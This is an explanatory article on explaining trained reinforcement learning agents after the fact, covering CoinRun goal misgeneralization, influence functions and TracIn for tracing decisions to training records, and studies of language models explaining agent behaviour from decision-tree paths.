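# Explaining reinforcement learning agents after the fact: descriptions from logs and attribution to training data

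## What can be explained about a trained agent, and from what records

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. It has produced programs that play games and control robots, and developers of large language models use it to shape how those models answer. Training usually produces a neural network that picks actions without giving reasons for them. Anyone who wants to know why an agent did something has to work it out afterwards, from the record of either what the agent did or the experience that trained it. This research field is called explainable reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers.

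### One game and its vocabulary

CoinRun is a run-and-jump video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it from the pixels on the screen. The game is simple enough to illustrate all the terms used here.

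The *state* is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, here the picture on the screen. (Strictly, the picture is an *observation*, since it may leave out part of the situation.) An *action* is one of the available moves, such as running right or jumping. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. If the policy is probabilistic, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one play through a level. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards, usually with a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

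Training relies heavily on two averages. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy after that. The *state value* $V(s)$ is the expected return if it follows its policy from the start in $s$. The difference between them is the *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Suppose the agent is in front of a pit, where jumping leads to the coin, worth 10, eight times out of ten and walking on always ends in the pit. If a half-trained policy jumps half the time, then without discounting $Q$ is 8 for jumping and 0 for walking, and $V$ is 4. The advantages are therefore +4 for jumping and −4 for walking, so training should make jumping more likely.

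Algorithms differ in how they get there. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate of what each action is worth under the best possible play and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ ranges over the actions available in $s'$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The policy takes the action with the highest $Q$.

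The CoinRun agents learned by a different method, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts among the most popular algorithms of its type. In each round, the agent plays for a while with its current policy, and the algorithm computes an *advantage estimate* for each action the agent took. It then adjusts the network in many small steps, making actions with a positive estimate more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. The agent plays the next round with the new policy. In the original paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), once an action's probability has moved by more than a set proportion from its value at the start of the round, moving it further does not improve the training objective. With a limit of 20 per cent, for example, raising the probability of a good action from 0.50 improves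 the objective only up to 0.60.

PPO is therefore a form of *online* learning, in which the agent keeps collecting experience as it learns. In *offline* learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Both use *training records*, each of which stores one piece of experience. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists what a PPO record contains: the state, the action, the reward, the log probability the policy gave to the action, an estimate of the state's value, and the advantage estimate. Only the state, action and reward record what happened. The algorithm computes the advantage estimate, which can be wrong.

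### Four questions, and the access each one takes

Suppose the trained CoinRun agent jumps where there is nothing to jump over. Someone watching may want to know why it jumped there, how it plays in general (for instance, whether it always jumps near walls), whether the jump is a sign that something has gone wrong, or which experiences in training produced the habit.

"Explaining the agent" can mean answering any of several questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, "It jumps whenever a wall is close" could be a good description of the policy without identifying which training levels led to that behavior. Researchers have also studied some kinds of explanation more than others. Saulières counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action, and 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions.

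The questions require different kinds of access. A *behaviour log* is the stored record of what a trained agent observed and did. Querying the policy means choosing states, presenting them to the agent and seeing how it responds. The parameters are the network's weights, and a gradient gives the direction and rate at which some output or loss changes as the weights change. A training log holds the training records, sometimes with *checkpoints*, which are copies of the network saved during training.

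| Question | Behaviour log | Querying the policy | Parameters and gradients | Training log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Yes | Lets one test the answer in altered states | Optional | No |
| What does the agent do in general? | Yes, from many situations | Lets one test the answer in altered states | Optional | No |
| Is something abnormal? | Yes, plus a standard of normal behaviour | Optional | No | No |
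| Where did it learn this? | Only for the decision in question | Not sufficient | Yes, for influence estimates | Yes |

The column on querying matters because a method that doesn't look inside the network may still need access to the agent. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains agents from observed states and actions alone. The method fits a readable imitation of the agent using DAgger, an algorithm that gathers states from both the agent's play and the imitation's play. Old logs would not be enough for this, because someone has to query the agent for its action in each state that only the imitation reached.

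Methods of this sort treat the agent as a black box, but influence methods, which trace a decision to training records, need access to its internals. The title of the best-known paper, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), is a little misleading because it uses "black-box" to mean a model too complicated to read. The paper's method requires the model's gradients and products of second derivatives with vectors. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposes an alternative that requires gradients, checkpoints and the loss function. An outside auditor who can only send states to an agent and observe its outputs can use neither method. Retraining the agent without a record would avoid the need for gradients, but it requires the entire training set-up and the computing time to run it again.

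### Convincing and wrong

A *post-hoc explanation* is produced after training by a method that is not part of the agent. Very often, the method fits a *surrogate model*, a simpler, readable model such as a decision tree, to imitate the policy, and people then read the tree instead of the network. The tree may not choose actions in the same way as the network it imitates. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it matches what actually produced the behaviour and *plausible* if people find it convincing. They were writing about language-processing systems, but the distinction does not depend on language.

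CoinRun is an unusually clear example of a description that fits an agent's behaviour in training but fails to predict what it does elsewhere. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The trained agent runs right, dodges the enemies and takes the coin, and nearly anyone watching would say that it goes right to get the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle of the level and found the same behaviour.

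A success rate alone would have hidden this, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels and found that it got the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

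The explanation "it goes right to reach the end of the level" is also incomplete. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it would have, so the coin had some effect on them. The agents could also have gone right because they were heading for a tall wall, but further experiments favoured "move right" over "move to the wall".

On the training levels, going right and going to the coin lead to the same key presses. A decision tree that checks the position of the coin and one that checks the distance to the right-hand wall could therefore both imitate the agent perfectly there. More logs from the same levels would never separate them, and it took a level unlike any in training to tell them apart. The usual score for a surrogate is *fidelity*, the share of decisions on which it agrees with the model. Both trees could score 100 per cent, even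 though at least one of them would be wrong about why the agent acts as it does.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a popular explanation of agents trained on Breakout and found that saliency maps, heat maps of the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, did not support it. In this Atari game, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents are said to learn to aim the ball at "tunnels", gaps dug through the wall. The maps are bright around a tunnel, so if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers shifted and mirrored the bricks, and in some trials moved the ball and paddle too, but the pattern did not carry over. The agent may still aim at tunnels sometimes, but the heat map is not evidence that it does. The paper also surveyed 46 claims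 about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and three of the 46 had more direct experimental support.

A good result in a user study does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether an explanation helps people perform better does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely in the field, only 55 ran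 a user study. More such studies would be useful for finding out what people understand.

Explanations should not be required to be perfectly faithful, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out and will deviate from the model somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to grade faithfulness by task and by region of the input. In CoinRun, for example, "it goes for the coin" predicts the agent's moves on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, but fails on other levels.

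### Taking one experience away

There is an obvious test for whether a training record mattered: leave it out, train again, and compare. Write $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the training records and $\theta$ for the agent's parameters, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly parameters $\theta$ fit record $z$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over all records, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the parameters that minimise it without $z$. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the parameters, such as an action value or the probability of an action, the *leave-one-out effect* of $z$ is

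$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

For example, suppose an agent at a fork has taken the left road four times, with returns of 10, 8, 6 and −20. It estimates the value of going left as the mean of these returns, which is 1. The right road has a known value of 5, so the agent goes right. Removing the −20 raises the mean to 8, a leave-one-out effect of +7, and the agent goes left instead. Removing only the 10 lowers the mean to −2, an effect of −3, and the agent still goes right.

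In the fork example, retraining means averaging three numbers. For a neural network with a hundred thousand records, it would take a hundred thousand training runs, one per record. With an online agent, one must also choose whether to hold its later experience fixed or let the changed agent collect its own. Researchers are therefore interested in estimating the results of retraining.

### The influence function

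Koh and Liang borrowed theirs from robust statistics, where it dates back to the 1970s and 80s. Instead of deleting a record, one changes its weight by a tiny amount, works out how fast the parameters move in response, and extrapolates. Give $z$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the parameters become

$$\hat\theta_{\varepsilon,z} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

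The *influence function* is the rate of change of these parameters at $\varepsilon = 0$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{d\hat\theta_{\varepsilon,z}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ measures how strongly record $z$ pulls on the parameters, and in which direction. The *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. The steeper the rise, the less a given pull moves the parameters. Deleting a record means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated change in the parameters is $-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}(z)$. Multiplying $\mathcal{I}(z)$ by the gradient at another point $z'$ gives the influence on the loss there, $-\nabla_\theta L(z',\hat\theta)^\top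 H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, where $\top$ marks the transpose that turns the first gradient into a row, so that the result is a single number.

In the fork example, $\theta$ is a single number, the value of going left. The mean of the records minimizes the total loss when $L(z,\theta) = \tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, so $\hat\theta = 1$. For the bad trip, the gradient is $\hat\theta - z = 1 - (-20) = 21$. Each record has a second derivative of 1, so $H = 1$ and the influence of the bad trip is −21. Deleting it from the four records should therefore raise the estimate by about $21/4 = 5.25$, while the true increase is 7.

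The estimate is a quarter too low because deleting a record removes its share of the curvature as well as its gradient, and the first-order formula accounts only for the gradient. Here three quarters of the curvature would remain, so the corrected change is $5.25 / 0.75 = 7$. The error would be negligible with ten thousand returns in the average, but it can matter with four. The predicted new value is 6.25, still above 5, so the estimate correctly predicts that the agent would switch to the left road. If the right road had been worth 7, the estimate would have predicted that the agent would stay on it, when removing the record would actually have sent it left.

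The formula also assumes that training reached the minimum, and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks meet few of these conditions. Koh and Liang tested how much this affects the predictions by removing records and retraining. With logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. With a small neural network that had not finished converging, the correlation was still 0.86, after they added a damping term to keep the Hessian invertible. That network had only 2,616 parameters, because repeated retraining takes a lot of computation, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence about large networks.

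Influence scores can identify the training records behind a model's errors when its coefficients do not. "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" describes a model trained on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether they would return to hospital. The data was deliberately skewed by removing 20 of the 24 children under ten, which left four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger one than "child". The influence scores for a single misjudged child did, because the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next record.

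### TracIn

Where the influence function starts from the finished model, TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, follows the training run. Each time training uses a record $z$, the parameters take a small step. One notes the loss on the example of interest, $z'$, before and after that step, and credits the fall to $z$. Summed over the run, this gives an idealised score:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \left[ L(\theta_t, z') - L(\theta_{t+1}, z') \right]$$

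Here $t$ is the training step, $z_t$ is the record used at that step, and $\theta_t$ are the parameters just before it. TracIn's formulas write the parameters first. The records' scores sum exactly to the total decrease in loss on $z'$. Records with positive scores are called *proponents*, and those with negative scores are called *opponents*.

Computing this directly would mean knowing $z'$ during training. But a step of gradient descent moves the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, z)$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size, and for small steps the fall in loss is close to a product of gradients:

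$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, z)$$

The dot is the dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that a step taken to fit $z$ also improves the fit to $z'$. If each step uses a batch of $b$ records, each gets a $1/b$ share. The practical version evaluates the product at $k$ saved checkpoints only:

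$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_{t_i}, z) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta_{t_i}, z')$$

where $\theta_{t_i}$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the step size in the stretch of training before it. In reinforcement learning the thing to explain is seldom a loss. Hu and colleagues state the method for any differentiable quantity $f(\theta)$, such as the log probability of an action, by putting $\nabla_\theta f$ in the place of the gradient at $z'$; the score then measures how far the record pushed $f$ down.

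None of this estimates the leave-one-out effect, as the fork example shows. Suppose the agent estimates the left road's value with a running mean, starting from 0 and updating after each trip (gradient descent with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4). With the trips in the order 10, 8, 6, −20, the estimate goes to 10, 9, 8 and then 1, and tracing attributes a fall of 7 to the bad trip. If the bad trip comes first, the estimate goes to −20, −5, −0.67 and then 1, and tracing attributes a fall of 20 to it. The data, the final value and the leave-one-out effect are the same in both runs. More generally, the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that other methods define influence by changes to the training set, while TracIn keeps the set fixed and follows the parameters over time. Garima and colleagues consider the checkpoint version better than the ideal one in one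 sense, because it ignores the order in which examples happened to appear in a particular run.

Leave-one-out can miss the influence of repeated experiences. Suppose the agent had made the −20 trip twice. The mean of the five returns is −3.2, and removing one of the bad trips raises it to 1, still below 5. Leave-one-out would therefore find that neither trip affected the choice, although removing both would send the agent left. Tracing attributes part of the choice to each trip.

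Garima and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the images in a standard dataset and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking held more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for the influence function and for a third method. The experiment did not test how well the scores predict the result of retraining. The product of gradients did closely track the actual change in loss at each step, with a correlation of 0.978 on a small digit classifier. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using gradients from only a few selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

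Papers differ in what the sign of an influence score means. A positive TracIn score means that the record lowered the loss on $z'$. In Koh and Liang's formula, a positive influence on the loss means that giving the record more weight would raise the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses Koh and Liang's sign, so a positive score marks a record whose removal should make the model less confident in its prediction.

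All of these definitions treat the list of training records as fixed, which suits offline learning. In online learning, a record changes the policy, and the changed policy then collects different records. Hu and colleagues note that this effect on later records passes through random sampling, which is not differentiable, and that the error from ignoring it may compound from round to round.

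## Explaining one action from observed states and actions

People who ask why an agent took a particular action usually want an answer in ordinary language. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) answers questions about a robot's behaviour by filling in sentence templates, which limits the answers to forms that someone wrote in advance. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a large collection of human explanations to produce rationalisations, which sound more natural. But a program trained on people's reasons for a move learns why a person would make it, and it gives the same explanation when an agent makes that move for a different reason.

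Large language models can explain an action without examples collected for that purpose, but the same objection applies to them because they also learned from what people write. Zhang and colleagues try to make the explanations reflect the agent by giving the language model a readable imitation of the agent's policy.

### One move, two strategies

The researchers test the method mainly in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Two agents, a medic and an engineer, move around a grid of 20 rooms. The engineer can clear rubble, which sometimes hides a victim, and the medic can rescue victims. Neither knows what a room contains until one of them has been there. The researchers use three agent strategies. A Search agent explores every room first, a Rescue agent deals with rubble and victims as it finds them, and a Fixed agent ignores rubble and victims and walks a set pattern.

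In the paper's main example, the engineer is in room (1, 0) and moves east. A Rescue engineer would do this to reach some rubble, and a Search engineer would do it to reach an unexplored room. The move therefore fits both strategies, and only the next move would distinguish them.

The first step of the method is to fit a decision tree that imitates the policy. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether a certain room contains rubble, and each route through the questions ends in an action. With $\pi^*$ for the agent's policy, the fitted tree is

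$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s^*, a^* \sim \pi^*}\left[\mathcal{L}(s^*, a^*, \pi)\right]$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of trees allowed and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises a tree for choosing differently from the agent, which took action $a^*$ in state $s^*$.

Averaging only over states from the agent's own play leaves the tree with no examples from states the agent never reached. An imperfect tree will sooner or later choose a wrong action and reach such a state, where it is likely to go wrong again. DAgger prevents this by working in rounds. In each round, it lets the current tree act, collects the states the tree reaches, records the action the agent would take in each, adds these pairs to the data and fits a new tree.

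The second step is to follow the tree from root to leaf for the given state. Each question along the way yields a fact, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", and these facts make up the *decision path*. A Search engineer's path consists mostly of facts about which rooms someone has explored, while a Rescue engineer's path consists mostly of facts about where there is rubble. The method can therefore distinguish two agents that have just made the same move.

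The third step is to put the path into a prompt with four parts. The first part describes the environment and has to correct some of the language model's default assumptions, such as that rubble blocks the way. The second explains how to read the path. The third gives three worked examples by a human expert, one for each strategy. The fourth gives the path and the action to explain, and is the only part that changes between questions.

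A path can be hard to interpret. One worked example lists 32 facts, most of them about where the engineer is not and which rooms have no rubble. The expert, who did not know the agent's strategy, concluded that the engineer was mainly looking for rubble, but the paper labels the example as a Search agent's. The label may be a mistake, the agent may have finished exploring, or the expert may have misread the path.

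The second part of the prompt also makes the questionable assumption that the agent "looks at" the features in the path, although only the tree is known to use them. The explanation is therefore only as reliable as the tree's approximation of the agent.

### How often the explanations were right

A human expert scored explanations by GPT-4, 20 for each combination of strategy and type of state. One of the two baselines replaced the path with a sample of states and actions from the agent's play, and the other gave GPT-4 no information about how the agent behaves. In a short-term state, the agent's next step achieves its goal. In a long-term state, reaching the goal takes longer, and in an ambiguous state, the move fits both Search and Rescue. The table shows selected results as the percentage correct.

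| What GPT-4 had to get right | Agent and type of state | Tree path | Sampled actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Rescue, long-term | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| Strategy | Rescue, ambiguous | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Strategy | Search, long-term | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Strategy | Search, ambiguous | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy | Fixed | 80 | 5 | 0 |
| Specific goal | Search, long-term | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Specific goal | Search, short-term | 70 | 95 | 90 |
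| Next action | Rescue, short-term | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| Next action | Search, ambiguous | 90 | 5 | 30 |
| Next action | Fixed | 40 | 65 | 35 |

The ambiguous Search states are the best evidence for the method. With the path, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 18 cases out of 20, and with either baseline it never did. Without the path, it tended to describe every agent as a rescuer. That guess happened to be right for Rescue agents, so the baselines scored reasonably well there, but it was wrong for nearly every Fixed agent. Twenty cases is a small sample, and 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 70 to 97 per cent, but the difference from the baselines' zero is far too large to be due to chance.

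The method was much worse at identifying the agent's specific goal. For a Search agent, it did so in only 25 per cent of long-term states. This was still better than the baselines, but GPT-4 usually recognised that the agent was exploring and named the wrong room. In short-term Search states, GPT-4 did worse with the path than with no information about behaviour. The paper's summary omits this result and lists long-term Rescue states as the only case where the method did not do best.

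The path was also a poor guide to what a Rescue agent would do after reaching a short-term goal. GPT-4 correctly predicted the next action in 40 per cent of these cases when given the path, and in 75 per cent when given sampled actions. Zhang and colleagues argue convincingly that the path covers only the questions that bear on the current action, so it contains little about what comes next once that action has achieved the goal. They suggest adding the full observation to the prompt.

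A model can predict an agent's action without being able to explain it. With sampled actions, GPT-4 predicted the Fixed agents' next move 65 per cent of the time but almost never recognised their strategy. It noticed that they kept moving north and south but didn't work out why.

The comparison with sampled actions has a weakness, because the two prompts differ in format as well as content. GPT-4 receives the path as plain sentences, while the baselines present each room as a row of ones and zeros to save space. A single observation took about 1,200 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads) in words and about 440 in the compressed form. In the first version of this work, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), only five sampled pairs fit into the prompt. Current models can read far more than that, so it would be worth repeating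 the comparison with hundreds of pairs in plain words. The path might still do better, but probably by a smaller margin than 90 to 0.

In a larger test, GPT-4o ranked explanations by comparing them with an automatically generated correct one. The test covered four language models and two further games, with 100 samples per setting. The path version usually ranked first. But when GPT-4 wrote the explanations for Pacman, GPT-4o ranked the version without any information about behaviour first for correctness in 40 per cent of cases, and the path version first in 32 per cent.

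The path also reduced *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as fact. The 2025 paper shows the rates only in a chart, but *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the numbers alongside the same accuracy results. Depending on the setting, 0 to 15 per cent of the explanations based on a path contained a hallucination, compared with 12 to 60 per cent of those written without information about behaviour. Sampled actions sometimes increased the rate. For Fixed agents, 57 per cent of the explanations based on sampled actions contained a hallucination, compared with 30 per cent of those written without information about behaviour, apparently because GPT-4 claimed less when it had less information.

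### What a log alone allows

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as using only observed states and actions, but DAgger has to query the agent and needs an environment in which the tree can act. For example, a partly fitted tree may send the engineer back into a room it has just cleared. If the real engineer never does this, its log won't contain the action it would take next.

The first version of the method came closer to needing only observations. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues fitted the tree to recorded runs of the agent, which would work with an old log. The 2025 paper gives accuracy figures only for trees fitted with DAgger, so it is hard to know how much worse a tree fitted to a log would be. The difference may be small here, because DAgger is most useful when the tree has to act on its own. This tree only has to explain actions in states the real agent reached, which are the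 states a log covers best. The claim that observations are enough could therefore be roughly right, although the 2025 method does not demonstrate it.

Even with DAgger, the trees were imperfect copies. Over 5,000 episodes, the tree chose the same action as the original policy 82.94 per cent of the time for the Search engineer, 96.42 per cent for the Rescue engineer, 77.90 per cent for Pacman and 75.02 per cent for BabyAI, a grid game in which the agent has to find a red ball. The system explains an action only if the tree would have chosen it too. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves about a quarter of the actions in BabyAI unexplained, and these could well include the odd ones that people most want to understand. Even when the tree agrees with the agent, it may do so for a different reason, as with the two trees that both imitate the CoinRun agent perfectly on its training levels.

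### Agents with known intentions

To score an explanation as right or wrong, the researchers had to know what the agent was trying to do. They knew this because the annotated behaviour came from heuristic policies, which are hand-written rules. None of the accuracy figures above concerns a policy that an agent learned by trial and reward.

There may have been no other way to get a reliable answer key, but the choice makes the task easier. A rule such as "explore every room first" already consists of the kind of tests used in a decision tree, on the same features. A trained network may depend on a combination of features that has no short description, or on something nobody thought to put in the tree. The worked examples in the prompt also help because they cover all three strategies. GPT-4 was therefore to some extent picking from a list, and nobody could write such a list for a policy whose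 strategies are unknown. The 90 per cent result shows that a path can convey a tidy strategy the researchers already had in mind, but not that the method could discover an unexpected one, such as the CoinRun agent ignoring the coin. The method could not be applied to that agent at all, because it needs structured facts as input and the agent sees only pixels.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not match the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people get by with rough ideas of what their pets want. This seems right for someone who works next to a robot and needs to stay out of its way. It is much less reassuring for someone looking for faults, because those are likely to occur where the agent departs from the explanation.

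### What readers noticed

The method helped people predict what an agent would do. In the 2025 study, 29 participants, mostly students, watched an animation of an agent and guessed its next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that looked false, and guessed again. The explanations came from the method, GPT-4 with sampled actions, a template that wrote out the path, or a human expert.

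People predicted significantly better with the method's explanations than with the template, sampled actions or no explanation. The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports odds ratios of about 14, 18 and 4 for the three comparisons, but the main text gives 4 for the comparison with no explanation and the appendix gives 14. Some of the benefit over no explanation could also come from having a second look, since people always guessed without an explanation first. The study found no significant difference between the method and the human expert, but that comparison rested on only 16 pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong, too few to establish that the two are equally good.

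In the newer study, participants clearly preferred the method's explanations to the template's, had no significant preference between the method and sampled actions, and preferred the human expert to the method. The 2023 studies were more favourable to the method. Participants in both (32 in the first, 40 in the second) did not prefer the human expert, and those in the second preferred the method to sampled actions. The newer study therefore weakens the claim that people like the method's explanations as much as an expert's, but supports the claim that they learn something from them.

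The most worrying result is that participants were not significantly more likely to mark an explanation as containing a hallucination when it did contain one. The data are too thin to support Zhang and colleagues' firm conclusion that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. The estimated odds ratio was 1.62, where 1 would mean no ability to tell, but the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.26 to 10. The results are therefore compatible with readers being quite good at spotting false statements, or worse than chance.

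The evidence that false statements do not put readers off is somewhat better. In *Understanding Your Agent*, half of the explanations based on sampled actions contained something false, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people liked these explanations and the others. People may not have noticed the errors, or may not have minded them. Interviews in the later study partly support the second possibility. Some participants recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy and still liked it as much or more, because they thought it could have been true of another agent.

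In a further experiment in *Understanding Your Agent*, ten participants could ask GPT-4 follow-up questions about an explanation. Like the language model, they tended to assume a Rescue agent, and they found the conversation helpful mainly when the agent was searching instead. But GPT-4's answers had the same source as the original explanation. In a conversation printed in the first version of the work, someone asks why the medic did not consider a victim in a nearby room. GPT-4 replies that the path does not include the victim, so either the observation did not include the victim or the medic did not take the victim into account. A third possibility is that the medic's policy did take the victim into account and the tree failed to copy that.

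### Explaining agents that really learned

Later studies have looked at trained agents, for which there are no known correct explanations to compare against. The benchmark *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) used language models to explain agents trained with PPO on two simple physics games. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft with small engines. Instead of a tree, the language model received a list showing how much each input had contributed to the action. The researchers calculated these contributions with Integrated Gradients, which needs the policy network itself, so a log would not have been enough.

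The benchmark compared three ways of generating explanations. The simplest was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps before answering. The second was a tree search in which the model drafts an explanation, criticises it, rewrites it and scores the result, then continues from the most promising draft. The third was fine-tuning, or further training, on 500 checked examples per game. Experts scored the explanations of 15 states per game from 0 to 2 for soundness and fidelity. *Soundness* is whether the explanation gets the physics right and connects the action to the agent's goal. *Fidelity* here is whether it mentions the inputs that contributed most, which is different from the fidelity of a surrogate model.

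On Lunar Lander, GPT-4o averaged 1.05 for soundness with simple prompting and 1.84 with the search. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.48 to 1.00 with the search and to 1.90 with fine-tuning. The fidelity scores were similar. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored the maximum of 2.00 on both measures with the simple prompt, so the test was already too easy to evaluate newer models.

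An explanation can get a perfect fidelity score without being faithful to the policy, because the score only checks whether the explanation repeats the top of the list of contributions given in the prompt. It therefore measures how well a model turns that list into prose. If Integrated Gradients gave a misleading list, a misleading explanation would get full marks. The soundness score has a more serious problem, because it gives 0 to an explanation that contradicts the agent's goal. One of the paper's examples of a zero is "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad", but badly trained agents do sometimes move away from the pad, and this would then be the true explanation. The soundness score thus rewards the same charitable reading that led GPT-4 to mistake searchers for rescuers.

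Belouadah and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the scoring, by taking a majority vote of three. The vote matched the experts' soundness score in 76.3 per cent of cases, but the experts had given a 2 to 148 of the 198 explanations, so a judge that always answered 2 would have been right 74.7 per cent of the time. The vote was still more useful than such a judge, because it caught 66 per cent of the unsound explanations, and 80 per cent once the researchers had added more of them. It recognised only one of the 12 explanations that the experts thought partly sound. It often gave incomplete explanations full marks because they were fluently worded and had a few correct details.

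Another approach is to show the language model the log itself instead of a tree or a list of contributions. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) investigated whether models can understand an agent from its history of interactions. Belouadah and colleagues summarise the result as largely negative, with current models struggling to work out an agent's intentions without extra help. A 2026 workshop paper by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, gave models the easier job of explaining failures. The researchers trained agents with a neural-network version of Q-learning and collected 47 failures in Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, and 44 in Lunar Lander. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 had to explain each failure from the last move in Frozen Lake or the last 50 steps in Lunar Lander.

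Lunar Lander is a standard test, and a language model's training data will include a great deal about it, so the model might explain a crash from memory without using the log. To test this, Suntharamoorthy and colleagues removed the game's name from the prompt and reversed the way it presented the state. Explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, though their helpfulness scores did not fall. Explanations by DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. This fits the idea that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied partly on memory. The differences were modest, and the researchers note that a model might still recognise the game after these changes.

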